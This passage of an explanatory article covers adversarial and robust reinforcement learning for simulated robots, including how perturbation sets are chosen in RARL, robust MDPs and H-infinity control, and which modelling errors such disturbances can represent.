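# Choosing the disturbances for adversarially trained policies

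## What is a policy trained against an adversary?

A policy is the rule by which a robot, or any other automatic agent, picks its next action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network that engineers train in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). Simulators are cheaper and safer than hardware, but they never match reality exactly. Real floors can be slicker than simulated ones, real motors can be weaker, and people bump into robots. The difference between the simulator's behaviour and the real system's is the reality gap, and because of it a policy that walks well in the simulator may fall over in the real world.

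One remedy is to train the policy, called the protagonist, in a simulator it shares with a second learner, the adversary, which chooses disturbances and earns reward when the protagonist does badly. Before training, someone has to decide which disturbances the adversary may use, called the perturbation set. What the method can guarantee depends on this set.

### The robot's decision problem

Suppose a two-legged robot has to walk forward while someone may push it. The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (for the robot, the angles and velocities of its joints), a set of actions (the torques its motors can apply), a reward for each step, and transition probabilities $P$. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the robot is in state $s'$ one step later. "Markov" means that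 these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

A policy $\pi$ gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. As it runs, the robot collects a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their expected discounted sum:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Grand-Clément (2026) mentions in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the chance, at each step, that the process stops and gives no further reward.

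Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return under one fixed $P$, that of the undisturbed simulator, which is called the nominal model. If the real floor has a different $P$, the policy's return in training is a poor predictor of its return there.

### Adding the adversary

Now let the adversary push. In the game that Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set up for simulated robots, both players observe the state at every step, both act, and the next state depends on both actions. Whatever reward the protagonist gets, the adversary gets its negative. The protagonist therefore looks for the policy that solves

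$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ R(\pi,\nu)$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all the ways of choosing disturbances that the perturbation set permits. This is the minimax objective. For each candidate policy one finds the most damaging permitted behaviour of the adversary, and one then keeps the policy that suffers least from it.

The same problem has a second form, which most of the theory uses. A push matters to the robot only through what it does to the next state. With no push, a certain step leads almost surely to an upright posture; with a sideways push of 30 newtons, the same step leads to a stumble half the time. So each permitted push amounts to a different set of transition probabilities, and the whole perturbation set becomes a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition functions. An MDP with such a set in place of a single $P$ is a robust MDP, and $\mathcal{P}$ is its uncertainty set. *Best-Effort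 Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives "ambiguity set" as an alternative name, and credits the model to papers of 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, though Grand-Clément traces the idea back to Satia and Lave in 1973. The objective now reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

One can also turn a robust MDP back into a game. In each round, the protagonist picks an action, the adversary picks the transition probabilities, and chance picks the next state. Grand-Clément shows that this works when the adversary's options in one situation do not depend on its choices in another, a property called rectangularity. Without rectangularity, the two forms can differ, because a basic robust MDP makes the adversary commit to one $P$ before the walk begins, whereas a player in a game may respond during the walk.

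### The choices that define a perturbation set

Defining a perturbation set requires several choices, beginning with the disturbance channel, which is the quantity that the adversary disturbs. A review article, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), sorts the field by channel into four families. The adversary may alter the transition probabilities, for instance by changing the friction of the floor. It may apply an external force. It may corrupt the action, so that the knee motor delivers less torque than the policy asked for. Or it may corrupt the observation, so that a sensor reading shows the knee as straighter than it is. In the last case, the adversary does nothing to the robot's body, and the robot stumbles because its policy responds to the wrong posture.

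The disturbances also depend on where the adversary can apply force. Pinto and colleagues let it push both feet of a simulated two-legged walker, the feet and torso of the half-cheetah, also two-legged, and only the foot of a one-legged hopper. An adversary that can only push the walker's feet will never push it in the chest, however long training lasts.

The budget limits the size of the disturbance. For pushes it is a maximum force. For corrupted actions it may be a mixing weight, the share of the final action that comes from the adversary. In a robust MDP it is often a radius. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes the common practice of admitting every transition distribution within some distance $\epsilon$ of the nominal one. With a budget of zero the method is ordinary training, and with an enormous budget the adversary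 can knock the robot down at every step, whatever the policy does.

The timing of a disturbance is less obvious than its size, but it can matter as much. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test tasks, describes its disturbances by mode and frequency as well as by type. The main distinction in the theory is between an adversary that chooses once and one that chooses again at every step. Floor friction naturally fits the first kind, and gusts of wind fit the second. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent picks one of two actions in each round. One action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the adversary decides which is which. If the adversary decides once and for all, the agent can toss a coin in the first round, see the result, and choose correctly from then on. If the adversary can swap the actions every round, the agent can do no better than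 toss a coin each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formulas in the notes give a worst-case return of about 4.3 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. A robot with some memory is in a similar position. After one slip it can infer that the floor is icy and shorten its stride, but one gust may not help it predict the next.

The damage an adversary can do also depends on what it can see. One that observes the robot's posture can wait to push until a foot is in the air, and one that also observes the robot's latest action can do more damage. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example. The adversary sets a single probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which is the chance of the worse outcome if the agent takes action $a$ and of the better outcome if it takes action $b$. An adversary that sees the action first chooses 0.9 against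 $a$ and 0.1 against $b$, which limits the agent to an expected reward of 55. With the same range of probabilities, an adversary that must choose without seeing the action does best with 0.5, and the agent's expected reward is 75. In the game of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary sees the state but moves at the same time as the protagonist, so it does not know the protagonist's current action.

### The guarantee and its condition

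Suppose that someone has made all these choices and has then solved the minimax problem exactly. Let $\pi^*$ be the resulting policy and $z^*$ its return under the worst transition function in the set. Then

$$R(\pi^*,P)\ \ge\ z^*\quad\text{for every } P\in\mathcal{P}$$

and no other policy has a higher floor over that set. The proof is immediate, since $z^*$ is by definition the minimum. For a $P$ outside the set the inequality need not hold. The return there may be higher than $z^*$ or far lower, and the mathematics gives no hint which. The *Robust Reinforcement Learning* review draws the same consequence: the variations that the adversary controls mark the limit of the robustness.

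Suppose the robot's disturbance set consists of pushes of up to 50 newtons on the feet. The guarantee covers a 49-newton push on the left foot, and any sequence of such pushes if the timing rule allows sequences. It does not cover a 20-newton push on the chest, unless that push happens to move the robot exactly as some permitted push on the feet would. The guarantee is also about expected return, so a single walk can have a return far below $z^*$ even when every disturbance is in the set.

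Nobody knows the true transition probabilities of a real robot, so the set $\mathcal{P}$ may not contain them. Grand-Clément includes, as an exercise, a version of the guarantee that allows for this. If one builds $\mathcal{P}$ from random observations of a fixed true system, the solution's return on that system is at least $z^*$ with a probability at least as high as the probability that $\mathcal{P}$ contains the system. If the set contains the true system 95% of the time, the return is at least $z^*$ at least 95% of the time. The guarantee still depends on how likely the set is to contain the disturbance.

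A guaranteed minimum return can also be correct but too low to be useful. Adding disturbances to the set can only lower $z^*$ or leave it unchanged. If the set includes a push that would knock over any robot, the guaranteed return is the return of a robot that has fallen.

### Why deep reinforcement learning only approximates the solution

For small problems with well-behaved sets, exact solutions are within reach. The standard method, robust value iteration, keeps a table with one value $V(s)$ for each state and updates it again and again by

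$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_{a}\left\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right\}$$

This is the ordinary method for MDPs with an added inner minimisation over the transition probabilities that the set permits after action $a$ in state $s$. When the set is convex and rectangular across states and actions, a computer can carry out that minimisation efficiently. For general sets, even convex ones, Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no one knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

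A walking robot has too many possible states for a table. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, the walker's state has 17 continuous coordinates, so a table with only ten values for each would need $10^{17}$ entries. The computation needed to find the game's equilibrium by the methods they considered also grows exponentially with the number of actions. They therefore replaced the table with two neural networks and the exact minimisation with alternating training. They improved the protagonist for a while against a frozen adversary, then froze the protagonist and improved the adversary, and repeated the process. They hoped to come close to the equilibrium without computing it.

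This shortcut gives up the guaranteed lower bound on return, because the guarantee needs the true minimum over the set of permitted disturbances and a trained adversary supplies only the worst disturbance that its training found. The return against that adversary is therefore at least as high as the true worst-case return, and possibly much higher. A robot that stays on its feet against a learned adversary has passed a hard test, but a permitted sequence of pushes that was never tried might still knock it down. Other deep-learning methods have the same weakness. Herremans and colleagues disturb a learned model's prediction of the next state by taking a few gradient steps, within a fixed radius, towards states of lower estimated value. In their experiments, one to three steps were always enough to reach an optimum, though perhaps only a local one, and they acknowledge that the method lacks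 formal guarantees.

### Domain randomization

There is a popular alternative with no adversary at all. In domain randomization, engineers train the policy across simulator parameters drawn at random from chosen ranges. Before each practice walk the simulator might draw a new floor friction and a new torso mass, and the policy learns to do well on the whole mixture. If $D$ is the distribution of the draws, the objective is

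$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\left[R(\pi,P)\right]$$

with an average where the minimax objective has a minimum. As Herremans and colleagues point out, all the added variety leaves the policy optimised for the average case.

The two objectives can lead to different policies even when they cover the same conditions. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two possible models of the world, which can be thought of as ice and carpet. One policy earns 0.5 on ice and 4 on carpet, and a second earns 1 on ice and 2 on carpet. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher average, 2.25 to 1.5, but the second has the better worst case, 1 to 0.5.

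Whether to train for the average or the worst case depends on what one knows about the conditions and how much harm a failure does. Pinto and colleagues objected to averaging because it presupposes a known distribution over model parameters, and because many policies trained that way are likely to fail in a different environment. The *Robust Reinforcement Learning* review notes that training for the worst case ignores how likely different conditions are, and so tends to make policies too cautious. For example, if ice turns up once in a thousand walks and a fall does no harm, there is little reason to shuffle on every surface.

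The two approaches are closely related, though. The minimum over a list of models equals the lowest possible weighted average over them, so we can think of the adversary as choosing the distribution $D$ that domain randomization takes as given. In both approaches, the designer also chooses the parameter ranges. If the simulator's friction never drops below 0.4, a floor with friction 0.2 affects neither the average nor the minimum.

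## Who chooses the adversary's disturbances in the original method?

The usual form of adversarial training for robots comes from robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues published in 2017. In RARL, the adversary is a neural network that learns when to push the robot, in which direction and how hard. Before training, the researchers decide which parts of the robot it can push and how hard it can push them. The idea of a game between a controller and an adversary comes from control theory, where engineers limited the adversary in a different way.

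### The game in control theory

Engineers design a controller (called a policy in reinforcement learning) starting from a mathematical model of the machine, and the model always contains errors. The *Robust Reinforcement Learning* review traces H-infinity control, one method for handling these errors, to the 1980s. The method is named after the mathematical norm that measures how badly a system reacts to its worst disturbance.

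The method compares two signals over time. One is the disturbance $w$, for instance a varying force on a pendulum. The other is the error $z$, for instance the pendulum's distance from upright. The engineer wants a controller for which

$$\int_0^\infty z^2\,dt\ \le\ \beta^2\int_0^\infty w^2\,dt\quad\text{for every disturbance } w$$

when the pendulum starts upright and at rest. The number $\beta$ caps the ratio of error to disturbance, so a lower $\beta$ is a stricter demand. (Control theorists usually write it as $\gamma$, the letter that reinforcement learning uses for the discount factor.) Moving everything to one side turns the demand into a game between the control signal $u$ and the disturbance:

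$$\min_{u}\ \max_{w}\ \int_0^\infty\left(z^2-\beta^2w^2\right)dt$$

Başar and Bernhard (1991), in *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, developed this reading at book length. The opponent's score rises with the error and falls by $\beta^2$ for every unit of squared disturbance. The disturbance can be any size, but a large one benefits the opponent only if it increases the error enough to outweigh this penalty. The engineer still decides where $w$ enters the equations of motion, and so which parts of the machine a disturbance can reach.

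Modelling errors can also be treated as disturbances. If the real pendulum is heavier than the modelled one, it will not move as the model predicts, and the difference can be represented as an extra disturbance acting on the model. Unlike random noise, this disturbance depends on the pendulum's own motion and can push the same way for a long time. It also creates a loop in which the error produces the disturbance and the disturbance produces more error. The small gain theorem gives a condition under which the loop dies down. If the controller keeps the error within $\beta$ times the disturbance, the system stays stable for every stable modelling error that produces a disturbance smaller than $1/\beta$ times the error. With $\beta = 2$, for example, the disturbance must be less than half the error, which keeps the product of the two ratios below 1. An H-infinity controller therefore has a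 perturbation set too, consisting of all modelling errors below a size set by $\beta$.

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied the game to reinforcement learning in a 2000 conference paper and a 2005 journal article. Both are called *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, as is the later review. Their system simultaneously learned an actor that controls the machine, a disturber that tries to upset it, and a critic that predicts future reward. To the ordinary reward they added a term $\beta^2w^2$, which rewards the actor for withstanding a disturbance and penalizes the disturber by the same amount. They noted that if $\beta$ is too small, the equations have no usable solution. The penalty on the disturber can then be so small that no controller can cope with the disturbances.

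Morimoto and Doya tested the system on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to swing up and balance. In a simplified linear version, the learned controller closely matched the one that H-infinity theory gives analytically. In the full task, they trained a standard controller and a robust one on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both learned the task, and the standard controller needed fewer swings. Morimoto and Doya then raised the mass to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3. Only the robust controller could still swing the pendulum up, although neither had been trained on the heavier pendulum. The experiment covers only one machine and one altered condition, but later experiments share its design of training against one kind of disturbance and then testing on changed physical parameters.

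### How RARL trains its two networks

Pinto and colleagues described their method, RARL, as an extension of Morimoto and Doya's, with deep neural networks for the two players. Morimoto and Doya's disturber is penalized for using force, so it concentrates its force on the moments when it does the most harm. The RARL adversary can use its full force at every step without a penalty, so the only restraint is a maximum that someone has to set.

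In detail, the alternating training runs as follows.

1. The researchers supply a simulated environment in which the adversary's points of attack are already fixed. Both players start as small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and random parameters.
2. The protagonist trains while the adversary stays frozen. The two act together in a batch of trial runs, and the program records each state, both players' actions and both rewards. It keeps only the protagonist's actions and rewards and passes them to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in steps small enough to keep each new version close to the last. From the protagonist's side, the pushes are just part of how the world behaves. This phase repeats for a set number of updates.
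3. The adversary trains while the protagonist stays frozen. The program collects new trial runs, keeps the adversary's actions and rewards this time, and improves the adversary with the same algorithm.
4. The program alternates between the two phases, for 100 iterations on the easiest task and 500 on the others.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist can overfit to a fixed one. A walker that is only pushed from behind could learn to lean back, and it would then fall the first time it was pushed from the front.

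*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists the problems that later researchers found with RARL. Zhang and colleagues showed that its alternating training can be unstable and fail to converge even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, about the simplest case in control theory. Others pointed out that the joint optimisation problem is hard in general, and that RARL has no explicit measure of risk and so cannot rule out catastrophic events. These criticisms all concern how well RARL solves its game, and would apply equally if the adversary pushed somewhere else.

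### The forces for each robot

The test robots are standard simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning tasks. Pinto and colleagues specified the adversary's forces separately for each robot. The conference version adds a sixth, the four-legged Ant.

| Robot | What the protagonist controls | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers the adversary picks per step |
|---|---|---|---|
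| InvertedPendulum | a force that keeps the pole on its cart upright | centre of the pendulum | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 joints | torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer | 2 joints | centre of the body | 3 |
| Hopper | 3 joints | foot | 2 |
| Walker2d | 6 joints | both feet | 4 |
| Ant | 8 joints | all four feet | 8 |

HalfCheetah and Walker2d are both two-legged robots that move in a plane, each with six joints and a state of 17 numbers. The adversary can push HalfCheetah's torso but not Walker2d's, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.

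The strength of the pushes is also set by hand. In the code Pinto released for these environments, the user calls a function to set the maximum adversary force, and the example for InvertedPendulum sets it to 6. The paper does not list the force limits used for its published results.

Pinto and colleagues wanted to raise the protagonist's expected return in the worst few per cent of conditions, a quantity known as conditional value at risk. Other methods fix the percentage and then look for conditions bad enough to fall within it, for example by varying friction and mass. RARL instead sets a limit on the adversary's force. A higher limit exposes the protagonist to worse cases in training, but no formula converts a force into a percentile, so the correspondence is loose. The researchers also warned that very large forces make learning unstable.

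### The case for choosing forces by hand

Pinto and colleagues gave two arguments for this design. The first is that nobody can consider every way in which a simulator and reality might differ. A walker that learned on carpet, for example, may have to cope with ice. The researchers therefore judged it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between training and use, such as friction and mass, and train on many combinations. They proposed using forces to stand in for the differences. Higher friction, for instance, acts like an extra force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. They hypothesized that a policy robust to all disturbances would also be robust to changed conditions.

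The hypothesis refers to all disturbances, but as the researchers noted, the space of possible disturbances may be larger than the space of the robot's own actions, and training cannot sample it evenly. A learned adversary helps by finding the harmful disturbances without trying the rest, but it searches only among the forces available to it. In the experiments, the Hopper's adversary pushes on only one foot, so the hypothesis as stated does not cover this case. The method replaces the list of uncertain parameters with a shorter list of contact points. Whether pushes at those points can imitate the modelling errors that matter is a separate question.

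The second argument is that designers have useful knowledge. The simplest adversary would have the same actions as the protagonist, like a driving instructor and a student fighting over a dual-control car. Pinto and colleagues preferred to aim the adversary at the robot's weak points. They also suggested giving it "super-powers" that no real opponent would have, such as suddenly changing the friction or a mass, though the adversaries in their experiments only apply forces.

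The first argument assumes that designers cannot foresee what will differ in use, while the second relies on them to know where the robot is vulnerable. These assumptions are in some tension but compatible, because it takes little insight to see that a one-legged robot depends on its foot, and much more to predict every property of the floors it will meet. Still, if the designer overlooks a weakness, the adversary applies no force there, and the protagonist gets no practice dealing with it.

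### What the experiments found

For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random starting points, and compared them with a baseline that the same TRPO algorithm had trained without an adversary. The first comparison used the ordinary simulator with no disturbance. These are the returns of the best policy from each method, with one standard deviation:

| Robot | TRPO baseline | RARL |
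|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Ant | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

When each method's best policy out of 50 is compared, RARL is ahead by about 7 per cent on HalfCheetah, 8 per cent on Walker2d and 3 per cent on Ant, and is level or very slightly behind on Swimmer and Hopper. The best policy is a poor guide to a typical one, though, and RARL looks better when all 50 are averaged, with a higher reported mean return on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. The researchers also reported a much smaller spread between runs on Hopper. On Hopper and Swimmer, the adversary therefore seems to have made poor runs rarer without improving the best one.

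Training against an adversary improved the return even without disturbances, which is surprising because ordinary training optimizes that return directly. An exact solution to the ordinary problem would achieve the highest possible undisturbed return, so TRPO alone must have stopped short of the best policy, and the adversary's disturbances must have helped it learn. This side effect is useful but isn't evidence of robustness, and later researchers who used a different adversary did not find it.

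To test robustness, the researchers next froze each finished policy, trained a new adversary against it, and measured the return under attack. The RARL policies did better than the baseline. Pinto and colleagues attributed this to training on similar adversaries, so the result shows that the protagonist learned to handle the kind of disturbance it had practised with, but gives little evidence about other kinds.

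The tests with changed mass and friction go further, because the simulator held both constant during training. HalfCheetah, for example, trained with a torso mass of 6.36, and the researchers tested it with masses between about 3 and 8. They also varied the friction coefficients of the walking robots, and for HalfCheetah and Hopper they varied mass and friction together. When the friction differed from training, the baseline's return fell significantly, while the RARL policies' returns fell less. For most combinations of mass and friction, RARL had clearly higher returns than the baseline. The researchers left out cases where a changed parameter made little difference, such as the mass of Swimmer or Ant.

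The paper's best evidence that forces can stand in for modelling errors is that a Hopper trained only against pushes on its foot also coped better with a heavier torso and different floor friction. However, the evidence comes entirely from simulation and covers only these two physical parameters. Friction also acts at the feet, where the adversary pushed Hopper and Walker2d.

The researchers used only one set of contact points for each robot. They did not train a second Hopper with pushes on the torso or a second Walker2d with pushes on the chest, and they did not report results for different force limits. We therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement depends on choosing the foot.

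They also made no comparison with random pushes at the same points, so the results do not show how much of the benefit comes from using a learned adversary rather than from pushing the robot at all. Learning could plausibly matter. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) returned to the control-theoretic game for four-legged robots and objected that forces drawn from a fixed distribution ignore the robot's current state, which makes it hard to find the most effective push. Their argument concerns the direction and size of the push and leaves open where on the body it should land.

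### Does RARL avoid specifying an uncertainty set?

Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that RARL "avoids specifying an uncertainty set by learning the adversary". He contrasts this with robust versions of Q-learning, in which the designer has to specify the set explicitly.

Nobody using RARL writes down transition probabilities or programs the adversary's behaviour. That behaviour is also learned, and it can be quite subtle. When the cart under the pendulum is still and the pole is tilted, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is vertical, the adversary pushes in the direction of the cart's motion, so that the pole falls unless the cart speeds up even more. With Hopper, it pushes horizontally against the motion while the foot is in the air, and once the foot is on the ground it pushes against gravity and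 reduces the friction.

But the permitted forces still amount to an uncertainty set, as any perturbation set does. If $F$ is the set of those forces, the possible transitions after action $a$ in state $s$ are

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a)=\{P(\cdot\mid s,a,f): f\in F\}$$

For Hopper, $f$ consists of two numbers, the components of a push on the foot, while the state consists of eleven. In a single time step, the adversary can therefore move the robot only to states on a two-dimensional surface within the eleven-dimensional state space, and the force limit sets how far that surface extends. Over many steps, the pushes can produce a wide variety of movements, but all of them start at the foot. Training teaches the adversary which points on the surface do the most damage, but it cannot add a dimension to the surface because the algorithm never alters the environment it is given.

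Rawat concedes most of this in the survey by calling the adversary's action space "problem-specific". However, the survey's examples do not quite match the original experiments. Rawat gives joint torques as the adversary's actions in locomotion, whereas Pinto and colleagues applied external forces to the body. Rawat also says they showed better transfer to physical robots than standard policies trained with the PPO algorithm, but the 2017 paper reports only simulations and a TRPO baseline.

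Pinto and colleagues did not claim that their method avoids the need to choose disturbances either. In their discussion of related research, they wrote that their approach "requires explicit parametric formulation of model uncertainty". This statement is hard to reconcile with their argument against listing uncertain parameters, and it may be a slip, but it describes the experiments well. For each robot, the uncertainty has an explicit form with a few parameters, which are the components of force at the points in the table. The researchers chose those points.

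## Which modelling errors can a given set of disturbances represent?

Pinto and colleagues let an adversary push their robots because they regarded modelling errors as extra forces. This is correct for a mechanical system, because if a real robot accelerates differently from the simulated one, some extra force on the simulated robot would make their accelerations equal. But that force may have to act where the adversary cannot push, exceed its force limit, or depend on something it does not observe. In each case, the disturbance set cannot represent the error, even though the error is equivalent to a force. A cart with one motor is a simple example.

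### A cart with the wrong mass

Suppose the cart stands on an open floor and its motor can only drive it forwards or backwards. In the simulator it obeys

$$ma=u+w$$

where $m$ is the nominal mass, $a$ the acceleration, $u$ the force from the motor and $w$ the force from the adversary. The motor can push with a force of at most $U$ in either direction, and the adversary's budget is $0.25U$.

Now suppose the real cart has mass $(1+d)m$, so that $d=0.25$ means a cart 25 per cent heavier than the simulated one. With no adversary, the real cart accelerates at $u/((1+d)m)$. The simulated cart does the same if

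$$w=-\frac{ud}{1+d}$$

For $d=0.25$, this is a force of $0.2u$ against the motor. At full power, the required force reaches the budget when $d$ is $1/3$ or $-0.2$, so the set covers masses from 0.8 to about 1.33 times the nominal mass. A budget of $U$ would cover any heavier cart, but lighter carts only down to half the nominal mass.

The range of masses also depends on how much of the motor's power the policy uses. If it uses at most half, the same budget covers masses from 0.67 to 2 times nominal. For a cart of 1.5 times the nominal mass, the budget falls short only when the policy uses more than three quarters of full power. The part of the error that the set omits may therefore never affect a policy that uses little power.

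When several errors occur together, their combined effect must fit within the same budget. At full power, a motor that delivers only 75 per cent of the commanded force needs $w=-0.25u$, which uses up the budget, and a cart that is 25 per cent too heavy leaves room for a headwind of only about $0.06U$. A designer who checks each error separately can therefore choose a set that omits the combination.

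Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, describe a heavier robot as one with an adversary applying force in the opposite direction. For the cart, this means opposite to the motor's force, which is not always opposite to the cart's motion. When the motor brakes, extra mass keeps the cart rolling, whereas a headwind would help it stop. To imitate extra mass, the adversary therefore has to adjust its force to the motor's. In the game of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary observes only the state, so it has to predict the motor's force from the cart's position and velocity. It can learn to do this against a deterministic policy, but it cannot predict the random part of a stochastic policy's actions.

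The set also contains many disturbances that an error in mass could not cause. When the motor is off, a cart at rest stays at rest whatever its mass, but the adversary may still push it with $0.25U$. Training against this set prepares the protagonist for gusts as well as heavy carts, which may lower its guaranteed return.

### Control delays

Next, suppose that the mass is right but each command reaches the motor one step late. The cart then receives $u_{t-1}$ where the simulator applies $u_t$, and the equivalent disturbance is

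$$w_t=u_{t-1}-u_t$$

If the policy switches from full power forwards to full power backwards, $w_t$ is $2U$, eight times the budget. The budget is large enough only if the policy never changes the force by more than $0.25U$ in one step. The adversary would also have to know the previous command, which it generally cannot infer from the cart's position and velocity.

Researchers who train real robots tend to simulate delay directly. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual randomised masses and frictions with disturbances to a humanoid's joint torques, reasoning that changes in such parameters are equivalent to torques. They still simulated a random delay separately. It lasted up to 10 milliseconds, slightly more than one step for a policy that acts 125 times a second.

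### Matched and unmatched disturbances

The force $w$ acts along the motor's axis, so it cannot represent a sideways push on the cart, however large the budget.

Control engineers call a disturbance matched if it enters the system where the controls act, and unmatched otherwise. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, define the two terms formally for a system whose next state is a sum of four parts:

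$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t)+Ax_t+Bu_t+v_t$$

where $x$ is the state, $A$ and $B$ are known matrices, $f$ is the unknown part of the dynamics and $v$ is noise. The matrix $B$ describes how the controls change the state. The error $f$ is matched if, at every state $x$, some control signal $g(x)$ satisfies $f(x)=Bg(x)$. For the cart, the row of $B$ for sideways velocity is zero, so no control signal can reproduce a sideways push.

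Unmatched errors are common in underactuated robots, which have fewer independent controls than ways of moving. Sinha and colleagues mention quadrotors and cars as examples. Walking robots are also underactuated, since no motor acts directly on the torso's position. Engineers often describe the torso's free motion with "virtual joints". Cha and colleagues disturbed these too, applying forces of up to 80 newtons to the robot's base. They left out torques on the base because they assumed these would be negligible.

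The external pushes in RARL therefore have an advantage over errors in the motors, because they can cause some unmatched disturbances. A push on Hopper's foot also acts on the free motion of the whole body, an effect that no combination of errors in its three joint torques can reproduce.

Experiments on cancelling disturbances show how much the distinction between matched and unmatched errors can matter. If a disturbance $w$ at the motors reproduces a modelling error, $-w$ removes it, so a controller acting through the motors can cancel the same errors that an adversary can add there. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao et al., 2021) adds such a controller to policies that were already trained. The controller estimates the difference between the nominal model and the real motion, and cancels the matched part, which is the part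 that the motors can reproduce.

In one simulation, a policy learned to swing up a pole on a 0.5-kilogram cart. With the added controller, it still succeeded consistently when the cart weighed 3 kilograms. The controller also helped in most of ten trials with random changes to the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length, but it failed in two trials with large changes to the pole's mass, which cause unmatched disturbances. A simulated quadrotor stayed close to its ideal path with two to five times its normal mass and inertia. The controller also helped it in a horizontal wind, but it still strayed from the path. The propellers push along the quadrotor's own axis, so it has to tilt before it can resist a sideways force.

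A policy can sometimes handle an unmatched error, though. The cart's policy with the added controller also handled a pole one third of the normal length, which is an unmatched change.

Some unmatched disturbances can also be rewritten as matched ones. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) mentions a technique for this called equivalent input disturbance. For example, suppose the cart's motor builds up force gradually and the policy controls how fast the force changes. A push along the motor's axis is now unmatched, since it acts on the velocity while the control acts on the motor's force. But a disturbance to the control would move the cart in the same way if it changed the motor's force at the same rate as the push changes. A push that grows steadily to 10 newtons over one second needs a disturbance of 10 newtons per second, whereas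 a sudden blow needs an infinite one. This conversion fails for the sideways push, because the motor cannot move the cart sideways.

### Disturbing the action

Tessler and colleagues proposed two formulations in which the adversary interferes only with the action. They objected that the theory of robust MDPs does not explain where the uncertainty set comes from. In their formulations, the designer chooses a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and this choice implicitly defines the set.

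In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step and performs an action of its own. With probability $1-\alpha$, the protagonist's action goes through unchanged. In the noisy action-robust MDP, the robot always performs a mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

of the protagonist's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$. Tessler and colleagues associate the first with abrupt interruptions, such as a sudden push, and the second with a constant interfering force.

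The probabilistic version is provably a special case of a robust MDP, with a convex and rectangular uncertainty set. It always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the noisy version, a randomised policy can be better than any deterministic one, as in games where a player benefits from being unpredictable.

The two versions represent different errors on the cart. With $\alpha=0.125$, the noisy adversary can subtract up to $0.25U$ when the motor is at full power, so it can represent heavier carts up to 1.33 times the nominal mass, as before. But it cannot represent a lighter cart at full power for any $\alpha$, because that cart accelerates as if the force were greater than $U$, and a mixture of two permitted forces is never greater than $U$.

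The probabilistic adversary cannot strictly represent a lasting change of mass if $\alpha$ is below 1. With $\alpha=0.125$, the cart behaves exactly like the nominal one in seven steps out of eight on average, whereas a heavy cart is heavy at every step. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that the probabilistic set is closely related to sets defined by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Such sets limit how much probability may move to other outcomes, but not how far away those outcomes may be.

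### Disturbing the observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) formulates the case in which the adversary alters only what the policy observes. In its state-adversarial MDP, the true state is $s$, but the policy observes another state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted neighbourhood $B(s)$. The policy chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. For example, a car may steer into a wall because a GPS error makes the wall seem a metre further left than it is.

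The effect on the cart is a disturbance of size

$$w=\pi(\nu(s))-\pi(s)$$

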